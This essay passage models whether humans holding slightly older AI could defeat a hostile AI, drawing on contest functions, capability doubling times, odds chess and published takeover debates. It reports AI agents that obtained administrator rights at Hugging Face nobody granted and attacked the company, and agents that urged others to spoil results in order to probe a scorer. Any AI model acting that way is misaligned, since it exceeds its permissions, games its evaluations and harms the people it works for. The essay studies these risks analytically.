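A constant lag gives much less protection if growth speeds up. If the doubling time falls to two months, a six-month lag gives a ratio of 8, and the defenders would have to cut their lag to three months to get back to 2.8. In general, the ratio is 2 raised to the number of doublings in the last *L* months. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The times add up to

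4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

In the model, infinitely many doublings happen before month 40. A six-month lag would mean a ratio of about 6 after 20 months and nearly 100 after 34. Physical limits would eventually end such growth, but perhaps too late for the defenders. This is how the model represents Good's intelligence explosion, and it lets people who expect the AI to win keep their conclusion without assuming that human capability stays fixed.

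### From a ratio to a chance of winning

A capability ratio of 2.8 doesn't yet tell us who wins. Economists who study wars, lawsuits and election campaigns handle this step with a contest function, which turns the two sides' efforts into a probability. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the competition for privileges such as a monopoly. In the notation used here,

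p = a^m / (a^m + h^m)

where *p* is the AI's chance of winning, *a* and *h* are the AI's and the humans' capability multiplied by their resources, and *m* is how decisive an advantage is. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote the formula with resources alone, but he noted that one could adjust each side's resources for their effectiveness, which is the part that capability plays here. If *m* is 1, a side that is twice as strong wins two times in three. If *m* is 3, it wins eight times in nine. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger side always wins, and Hirshleifer pointed out that this limit is the result of Lanchester's equations, a standard model of military combat. The Elo formula for chess has the same shape, because a difference in ratings is the logarithm of a ratio in strength. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in a survey of contest functions, mention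 uses from tournaments and sports to armed conflict.

The table gives the AI's chance of winning in four cases. The doubling time is four months unless the table gives another.

| Case | Capability ratio | Equal resources, m = 1 | Equal resources, m = 3 | Humans have 10 times the resources, m = 1 | Humans have 10 times the resources, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month lag | 1.7 | 63% | 83% | 14% | under 1% |
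| Six-month lag | 2.8 | 74% | 96% | 22% | 2% |
| Six-month lag, doubling every two months | 8 | 89% | over 99% | 44% | 34% |
| Humans frozen for two years | 64 | 98% | over 99% | 86% | over 99% |

With equal resources, the AI is more likely to win in every row, so having slightly older AI would not alone make the defenders likely to win. A tenfold advantage in resources reverses the result for a six-month lag, but does little for people whose capability has not improved for two years. In this model, greater decisiveness helps whichever side is ahead overall, although people who think the AI would win often stress how decisive an intelligence advantage is. With a six-month lag and ten times the resources, the humans are ahead, and raising *m* from 1 to 3 cuts the AI's chance of winning from 22 to 2 per cent.

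Whatever the value of *m*, the two sides are level when the humans' advantage in resources equals the AI's advantage in capability. Having ten times the resources, for example, makes up for a capability lag of 3.3 doublings, which is about 13 months if capability doubles every four months and less than seven if it doubles every two. The humans' actual advantage might start far higher, since they now hold nearly all the world's resources, but in *AI 2027* people hand the AI its factories before the fight begins. Holding human resources fixed while the AI takes over the economy would be the opposite mistake to the one Buterin describes.

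The choice of formula matters too. Hirshleifer's own purpose was to argue for a rival formula in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(h − a)))

He thought that the ratio form fits nearly ideal conditions, such as a uniform battlefield with full information, and that the difference form fits conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire or get distracted. The difference form is more favourable to the weak, because even a side that commits nothing has some chance of winning. But it is much less favourable to a side that stays a fixed time behind, because the absolute gap in capability keeps growing. With *k* = 1, equal resources and a six-month lag, the AI's chance of winning is 66 per cent when its capability is 1 and over 99 per cent a year later, when its capability is 8, although the ratio of capabilities hasn't changed. We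 have no record of such conflicts from which to judge which formula is more accurate.

Both formulas change smoothly, but many attacks have a threshold. For example, an AI that can almost design a working pathogen still has no working pathogen to attack with. Thresholds can also help the defender, since bricking up a door makes a burglar's skill at picking locks useless there.

Surprise also matters, because *h* should include only what the defenders use in time. OpenAI could switch off its agents, but that didn't help Hugging Face while OpenAI didn't know its agents were the attackers.

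The model also treats the conflict as a single contest. An AI might be able to try many times, while humanity can't recover from losing once. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance and the AI could make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.98^50 = 64 per cent

Real attempts would not be independent. After the first failure, people might shut the AI down, or they might treat the failure as a fault, patch it and carry on. Their response to early attempts would largely determine how many attempts the AI gets, which could matter as much as its chance of success in any one of them.

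### How fast AI capability doubles

The doubling time of four months is close to some published estimates, though these measure something narrower than capability. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to find the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time, which it calls the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the best models' horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

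The last figure is the least certain. METR's estimate was 109 days before it changed some of its tasks and testing software, and METR acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By May the test could no longer measure the best models well, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

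The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes similar measurements for hacking, with a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. It estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend and says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the models can do. It also has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt. Using METR's data on software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

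AISI's larger simulations involve small company networks with nobody defending them, though it plans to add active defences. Its results therefore show how quickly attackers are improving, but not how the gap between attackers and defenders is changing, which the lag model needs.

In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

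Human completion times are a weak point in all such estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or none had completed. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for the lag model, which uses the doubling time and not the length of the horizons. But METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The reanalysis couldn't test for this without more data.

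Some evidence suggests that the doubling time is getting shorter. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main result, that the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a point on that index always stood for the same number of doublings, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, as in the third row of the table. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change, and it attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

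The acceleration estimate is hard to judge from outside. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI producing still better AI sooner, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR had earlier found that steady exponential growth fitted its time horizons much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date, but that comparison used models released up to March 2025, before the speed-up began.

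The length of task an agent can complete does not measure its general capability, even within software. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, while real jobs depend on colleagues, background knowledge and goals that nobody has written down. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects the length of task they can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how its agents performed on its researchers' actual work. The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

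Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that the benchmarks greatly overstate how long a task AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He seems right that they overstate it, since an agent that fails at half of all three-hour research tasks is far short of the benchmark's 16 hours. Whether the gap is widening is less clear. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35 per cent) than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23 per cent), so the length of task they could do at a 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam looks instead at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, and finds much slower growth from June to October.

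Even a perfect measure of task length wouldn't measure the capability that matters in a conflict. An AI that can do eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as hard to defeat as one that can do four-hour tasks. If each doubling of task length multiplied that capability by only 1.4, a six-month lag would give a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.8. If the ability to do longer tasks made entirely new kinds of attack possible, the ratio could be far higher.

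### Chess at material odds

Chess offers evidence on how far starting resources can offset skill. Versions of the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero, trained to play with some of their own pieces missing, have played over a million games against people online.

In fast games, a knight's head start isn't nearly enough for top human players to match the chess engine Leela. Larry Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played 16 games against Leela, which started each game without one of its knights. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Nakamura won one game, drew two and lost 13. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent against the same version in 80 games, without a win. Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, won one game, drew seven and lost six in a match that included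 slower games, but according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), he won none of the ten he played at the same speed as Nakamura.

Humans do better with a bigger handicap. When Leela started without a rook, top-50 grandmasters won 9 fast games, drew 11 and lost 39, a score of about 25 per cent. In early 2026 Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Titled players of master strength and above played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) records one winner, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, by 20 points to 14.

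Time to think helps even more. In November 2025, players at a club in Jerusalem had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, against Leela, which played at its usual fast pace and handled up to a dozen games at once. Without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166, far below grandmaster level. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would break even against Leela without a knight. The knight estimate is shaky because only two games used that handicap, and Leela won both. If it is right, the Elo formula gives a player rated 2850 an expected score of about 81 per cent at knight odds. The same account estimates that the difference in quality of play between fast and slow games at rook odds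 is worth about 600 rating points.

So the same knight may be more than enough compensation in a slow game and far too little in a fast one. Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until its opponent overlooks something. The people who beat it in Jerusalem found ways to simplify, and they had to play very accurately. All of them scored at least 97 per cent on the playing site's accuracy measure. Defenders who can slow a conflict down and keep their systems simple should likewise get more out of their resources, but an attacker who can choose when to act would prefer a fast conflict.

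The fixed-capability assumption also holds by rule in odds chess, because the organisers exclude anyone they suspect of using an engine. The human players change little from year to year while the programs improve, so a fair game requires an ever larger handicap. At a similar event several years earlier, the handicap was a knight. An extra rook is a winning advantage with correct play, and a player who could consult an engine, even one a good deal weaker than Leela, would nearly always win with it. In terms of the lag model, somewhat older AI plus a large advantage in resources would be enough to win.

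Chess favors the defender in other respects. Both players see the whole board and know that the game has begun. Leela also can't gain extra pieces before the game, whereas the AI in most takeover stories spends years gathering resources before any open conflict.

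## Whether intelligence or tools make humans powerful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that people who make the takeover argument assume humans would face a superintelligence without AI tools, much as players in odds chess must play without an engine. They explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it.

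### Power without bigger brains

Narayanan and Kapoor first object to the ladder of species because intelligence has no good definition that covers different species, let alone a single scale. They also think the comparison should measure power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Human power has grown enormously while human biology has hardly changed. Better knowledge and tools let modern people alter the planet's climate, which their ancestors could not do. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a future AI should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people.

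Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, had used a similar argument in 2022. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his own. Barak and Edelman similarly argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that Newton's main advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and had more of other people's work to build on.

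These examples show that better brains can't explain the recent growth of human power. Brains may still have been necessary for it, since a chimpanzee with access to every human book would not invent the steam engine. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that humans differ in kind from other animals, and they compare the difference to a threshold in computing. Very simple machines can do only certain calculations. Past a certain point, a machine becomes universal, so with enough time and memory it can do any calculation that any other computer can. From then on, the limit is the resources of the whole system, not the sophistication of any one part. If humans have crossed a threshold of this kind, and can pool their efforts through language, printing and the internet, an AI might never surpass humanity in the way that humanity surpasses chimpanzees.

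But one universal machine can still be a million times faster than another. And if resources are the limit, an AI that ran on a large share of the world's chips would have a great deal of the resources that matter.

An AI can also use tools. If Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people wrote down, an AI that has read most of it starts with the same advantage. Grace's best guess was that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. But an AI might lack Bob's place in society. He can order the drinks because he has a bank account, legal rights and strangers who will deal with him, and people could refuse an AI all of these. Grace also pointed out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By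 this reasoning, an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would not produce new weapons by itself.

So on this argument, the outcome depends on who controls the laboratories, factories, money and computers, rather than on who is more intelligent. Humans start with control of nearly all of these, but they don't always get to decide who else has access. For example, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights at Hugging Face that nobody had granted them.

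### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear as being that greater capability will give AI systems more power, which will lead to a loss of human control. They say that people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable AI from gaining power, so these people try to make sure that a powerful AI's goals will match human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful, using methods such as monitoring, limits on what each system may access, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

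Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had drawn a related distinction between "superpowers" and "supercapabilities" in reply to Bostrom. Drexler pointed out that Bostrom defines superpowers relative to the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Supercapabilities are abilities that are enormous by present standards. Superintelligence would guarantee supercapabilities, but it would bring superpowers only if nobody else had built anything comparable by then.

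Suppose an AI could find a flaw in any program written before 2026. Today that would be a superpower. If every software company had already used a similar AI to find and repair the same flaws, the AI would be just as capable but much less powerful. We therefore can't judge how dangerous an AI is from its test scores alone. The distinction between capability and power doesn't show which situation to expect, and Drexler acknowledged that a leader in AI research could quickly open up a large gap.

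### Speed, forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for speed. Machines far outperform people at chess because the game rewards fast sequential calculation, and a person paired with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. They think few real tasks are like this. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole system.

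They argue that chance limits performance in many other tasks. Nobody can forecast an election perfectly, for example, because some of what decides it is unpredictable. They call the error that remains after the best possible forecast "irreducible", and they think skilled people are already close to that limit in many fields. They therefore make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

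They stress the part about self-interest because tests of AI persuasion often leave it out. In one set of tests they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, so they gave up nothing. Others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, but plenty of people give to charity without a machine persuading them. Success in such tests is weak evidence that an AI could talk a guard into opening a door.

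The prediction covers only part of the takeover argument. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, mostly hires people who don't know whom they work for, and taking a well-paid job is not against anyone's apparent interest. The prediction also omits hacking, which rewards fast and tireless search much as chess does. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis too, saying that it involves classified capabilities and would need separate treatment. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but a takeover by force would be a military event, and the speed exception might matter most there. For this reason, Drexler expected militaries to hand missile guidance and other fast decisions to machines.

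### People with short-term AI

Grace, Barak and Edelman, and Drexler all compared AI with assisted humans before Narayanan and Kapoor did, and each explains in more detail why the AI's lead might be small.

Grace argues that "human-level" capability rises as people get better tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. If people keep getting tool versions of whatever AI can do, an agent may never have an overwhelming lead over people with tools. The agent would still save the time it takes to pick up the tool, which matters most for small, quick tasks. For example, Grace says, people who are unusually good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but they probably don't choose better mortgages, because anyone choosing a mortgage will take a minute to find a calculator.

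Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems by how far ahead they plan. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its merits, such as a program or a design for a bridge. A long-term system pursues a strategy over years, and nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until they see the results. Taking over the world is a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that someone will build a capable long-term AI, and ask how it would fare against people with short-term AI. They imagine two rival firms, one run entirely by AI and the other run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

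For the AI to win this sort of contest worldwide, they argue, AI with long-term goals would have to be so much more useful than AI with short-term goals that anyone who didn't use it would fall badly behind. They doubt this because prediction gets harder the further ahead you look. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one over a few days, but over a long enough period neither does better than the seasonal average. If politics and business are similar, a brilliant ten-year plan has little advantage over a sensible one.

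They support this with test scores that Swedish men received when they entered the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and doctors 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent if leadership mainly required processing information quickly. But the executives' scores rise steadily with the size of the company, which could count against their argument. Differences between Swedish men are also weak evidence about a mind that could read every document in the company within hours.

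A reader of their essay raised a more basic objection. An AI doesn't need to be better at long-term strategy everywhere, because one plan that people fail to see through would be enough. A takeover also doesn't have to involve a long chain of forecasts. An AI could gather money and computers because they are useful in nearly any future, and revise its plans every day.

Drexler questioned whether highly capable AI has to be an agent. He proposed that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task. In his example, a translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and law, but use it only to turn one text into another. AI research could itself become a set of services, so the technology could improve quickly without any single system improving itself. Drexler expected that people would have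 such services, or at least could have them, before they faced a superintelligent agent. He conceded that the services could also help someone build a dangerous agent.

He also thought that people would have little reason to hand strategic decisions to machines. A machine that can make excellent decisions can also list excellent options, and people can choose from a list quickly. Officials revise American nuclear strategy over years, but it still allows for a response within minutes.

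### Assumptions that events have overtaken

Some of this reasoning predates AI agents that work for hours without help, and only part of it still holds. Drexler expected broad, highly capable services to come before capable agents. Companies instead trained general-purpose language models and began selling them as agents while the services were still far from comprehensive. Drexler wrote four years later that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his abstract model still fitted the facts quite well. It fits in one respect, since many customers can buy AI ability by the task. But the same system, given different instructions and permissions, may now translate a letter or break into a server.

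Hugging Face's staff used AI agents as tools to investigate the attack, which also makes Grace's distinction between tools and agents less clear. The useful comparison is now between people who use agents and agents acting on their own.

Barak and Edelman's account of training has dated the most. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had worked mainly in games and other simple settings, and they gave a reason why it might stay there. Suppose that a task takes *H* steps, that each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, and that the system gets a reward only if it finishes. Then

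chance of getting any reward = 0.99^*H*

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step has a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without failure, and about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing a thousand. Companies have found ways to reduce this problem, and they now use reinforcement learning to train language models on programming and research tasks that last hours or days. A strategy that takes years is well beyond anything METR has measured, so the claim that AI will have little advantage over such long periods remains untested.

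They also argued that a system trained on separate tasks would treat each task separately. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own later work. It would not accept a low score now to plant a faulty test that raised its later scores, because its training never rewarded it for its total score across tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, pressed others to spoil their own results so that the group could learn about the scorer. Urging others to make a sacrifice is different from making one, and none of this amounts to a plan lasting years. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that such systems care only about the task in front of them.

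Narayanan and Kapoor wrote more recently, and their essay depends less on how AI works internally. They did call the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably a major barrier to useful agents. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work show that this gap has narrowed but not closed.

### The jumbo jet and the tree shrew

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. In it, the blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues answer the complaint that intelligence has no clear definition with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide might count as larger or smaller than a person, and a hot-air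 balloon may have negative size if we go by weight. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Alexander and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to intelligence. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. If the world had contained only tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, it would be useful to say that something more intelligent was coming.

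This settles the objection about definitions, which the AI Futures Project suspects is not central to the disagreement. It is a weaker reply to the comparison with assisted humans, because the tree shrews have no Mozart of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor are asking whether the tree shrews would be safe with a slightly less gifted Mozart on their side.

The AI Futures Project has a better reply to the claim that people are already near the limit. It agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. There is no single human level, since the best person in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. Humans did not evolve to forecast elections, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the maximum. Forecasting has also improved within living memory, so today's best performance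 does not establish the limit. Someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, but Philip Tetlock's research later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and others found ways to combine many people's forecasts.

According to a footnote, forecasting might nevertheless be at its limit already, since nobody understands the limits well. The history is also ambiguous. Pundits gave way to teams with better methods and software, which is the sort of progress Narayanan and Kapoor credit to tools. This change shows that the limit was higher than people thought, but also that humans with tools kept moving towards it.

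One reader of the AI Futures Project's reply noticed that many of its examples level off. Each generation of athletes beats the last by less, and the largest ships of recent decades are not vastly bigger than the *Titanic*. The reader agreed with the overall conclusion but thought it would be better to show that AI differs from athletes, for instance because the number of transistors that fit in a building is still far from any physical limit.

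The AI Futures Project thinks the real disagreement is about self-improvement. It expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself between 2027 and 2035, and to become so capable that calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research already relies heavily on AI and that its role will probably grow gradually. Alexander and his colleagues agree that there need not be a sudden jump, but they argue that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the slope of Mount Everest.

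Narayanan and Kapoor's second answer is that their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI affects the world only when people put it to use, which takes time. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings and the way their employees worked. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that the speed of AI's effects depends on the boldest users rather than the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The users that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies start using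 their newest models at once.

Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument if an AI can gain power only through the uses people give it. But it weakens their comparison with assisted humans, because people who take decades to learn a tool will have little more than their present abilities in any conflict before then. A misaligned AI would not have to train people before using new tools. Fast adoption gives defenders their tools sooner, but it also puts AI in charge of more things sooner.

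### What the person adds

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is never more intelligent than people with AI has a simple justification. If a person can always hand a task to an AI and accept the result, then

ability of a person with an AI ≥ ability of the same AI alone

The argument depends mainly on people having the same AI. If the best AI has turned against people and the one they can use is six months older, they are guaranteed only the older one's ability. As in the lag model, a burst of self-improvement would widen the gap. The person also has to know when to defer to the AI, since overruling good advice makes the pair less capable than the AI alone.

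Even where the inequality holds, people using AI may be only as capable as the AI alone. A person standing on top of a train is taller than the train, as the paper on machine size points out, but hardly anyone would credit the person with the height. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the human contributes almost nothing in chess. Experiments would have to establish how many other tasks are like chess. If most are, people add almost nothing to what the AI can do, and the argument has shown that the AI's real opponent is another AI.

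People would still matter a great deal without being as clever as the AI. In Drexler's picture, they choose between options, and so decide what purpose the machines serve. They also contribute legal authority, property and physical labour, which an AI would otherwise have to buy, borrow or steal.

People still need to understand what they are choosing. Barak and Edelman hope that checking an answer will stay easier than finding it, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though it took thousands of years to discover. Checking works well for a proof and fairly well for a bridge, but by their own account it works badly for long-term strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence in advance. A president who picks one of five plans that all look excellent has real control only if whatever drew up the list described all five honestly.

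Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits and monitoring over having a person approve every action, because they think that person would either approve actions without properly checking them or lose out to a less careful competitor. They also expect a constant temptation to let AI do longer tasks from start to finish, but they think market pressure will counter it because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Companies can lose business over mistakes that customers notice, but in *AI 2027* the users of Agent-5 have no complaints about its work. The AI Futures Project thinks defence might be possible if only some AIs are misaligned, but sees no defence if the attacker's and defender's AIs both are.

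## How people working with AI compare with AI alone

Studies of people working with AI often do not separate whether AI increases what a person can do from whether the person adds anything to what the AI can do alone. A clerk with a calculator, for example, can do sums that would take hours on paper, but the clerk adds nothing to the arithmetic.

If AI raises what people can do, the assumption that human capability stays fixed is false. But how people with AI would fare against a hostile AI also depends on what the people add to the AI they use.

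### Two comparisons in the same experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, used the same data to address both questions. They collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

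On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the people did, working with the AI beat working alone by 0.46. When the AI did, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One group of researchers tested this on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. In identifying birds from pictures, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, but would have scored 73 per cent by accepting all of its answers.

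Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A short calculation shows how much this judgement is worth. Suppose that the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the person in a share *h*, and that their errors are independent. The person can improve on the AI only where the AI is wrong and the person is right, so

largest possible gain over the AI = *h* × (1 − *a*)

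For the birds, this limit is 0.81 × 0.27, or 22 percentage points, and the pairs gained 17. For the hotel reviews, it is 15 points, but the pairs lost 4. The people judging reviews often had the right answer when the AI didn't, but they couldn't tell when that was the case. The true limits are probably lower, since some cases are hard for both people and AI.

The formula also shows why the person's contribution tends to shrink as AI improves. If the AI identified 95 per cent of the birds correctly, the same person could add at most 4 percentage points, and would have to find the few errors without overruling correct answers.

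In principle, a person who can always hand a task to an AI is at least as capable as the AI. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision, and where the AI was better than the person at the task, people's changes to its answers made the results worse on average. Defenders who insist on making the final decision could therefore do worse than their own AI would alone.

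### The same comparisons with newer AI

Most of those experiments used older systems that classified things or made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. They built AI agents that search for new experiments, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had found 420 suitable papers, with 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone.

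Again, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse (interval 0.18 to 0.52) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 0.35 gap is larger than the one in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that people have become more of a hindrance. The estimate also comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

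The automation may have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they describe their own checks as small. An AI from a different company checked another 30 and found no wrong figures. Vaccaro and colleagues also include only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must involve AI that is no longer the best available.

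Pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Dividing the work matters for defence because most of the experiments in their 2024 analysis had the person judge the AI's answers, which is a poor role for the weaker partner. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the attack on their company, they had AI agents go through the log, but decided for themselves what to do when the commercial models refused to help. Decisions like that hardly appear in the 2024 analysis, because it excluded any task that the person or the AI couldn't attempt alone.

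People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers from the 2024 study and finds that most experimenters overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better when people got this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Security staff get such feedback on routine alerts but would get very little on a new kind of attack.

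### Chess teams

Chess players have worked with computers since the 1990s, so their results show how a person's contribution changes over decades. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer, and it ended 3–3. "Freestyle" tournaments followed, which allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won one in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributed the win to how well the amateurs directed their machines. In his view, weak players with a good process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process.

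In the same year Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, played a match lasting many months against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. He won two games and drew a third. He had only an ordinary PC and shop-bought software, according to an account quoted in *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?*, a computer chess forum discussion. If that is right, a person with a weaker machine beat a stronger one, as defenders would have to do if their AI lagged behind the attacker's.

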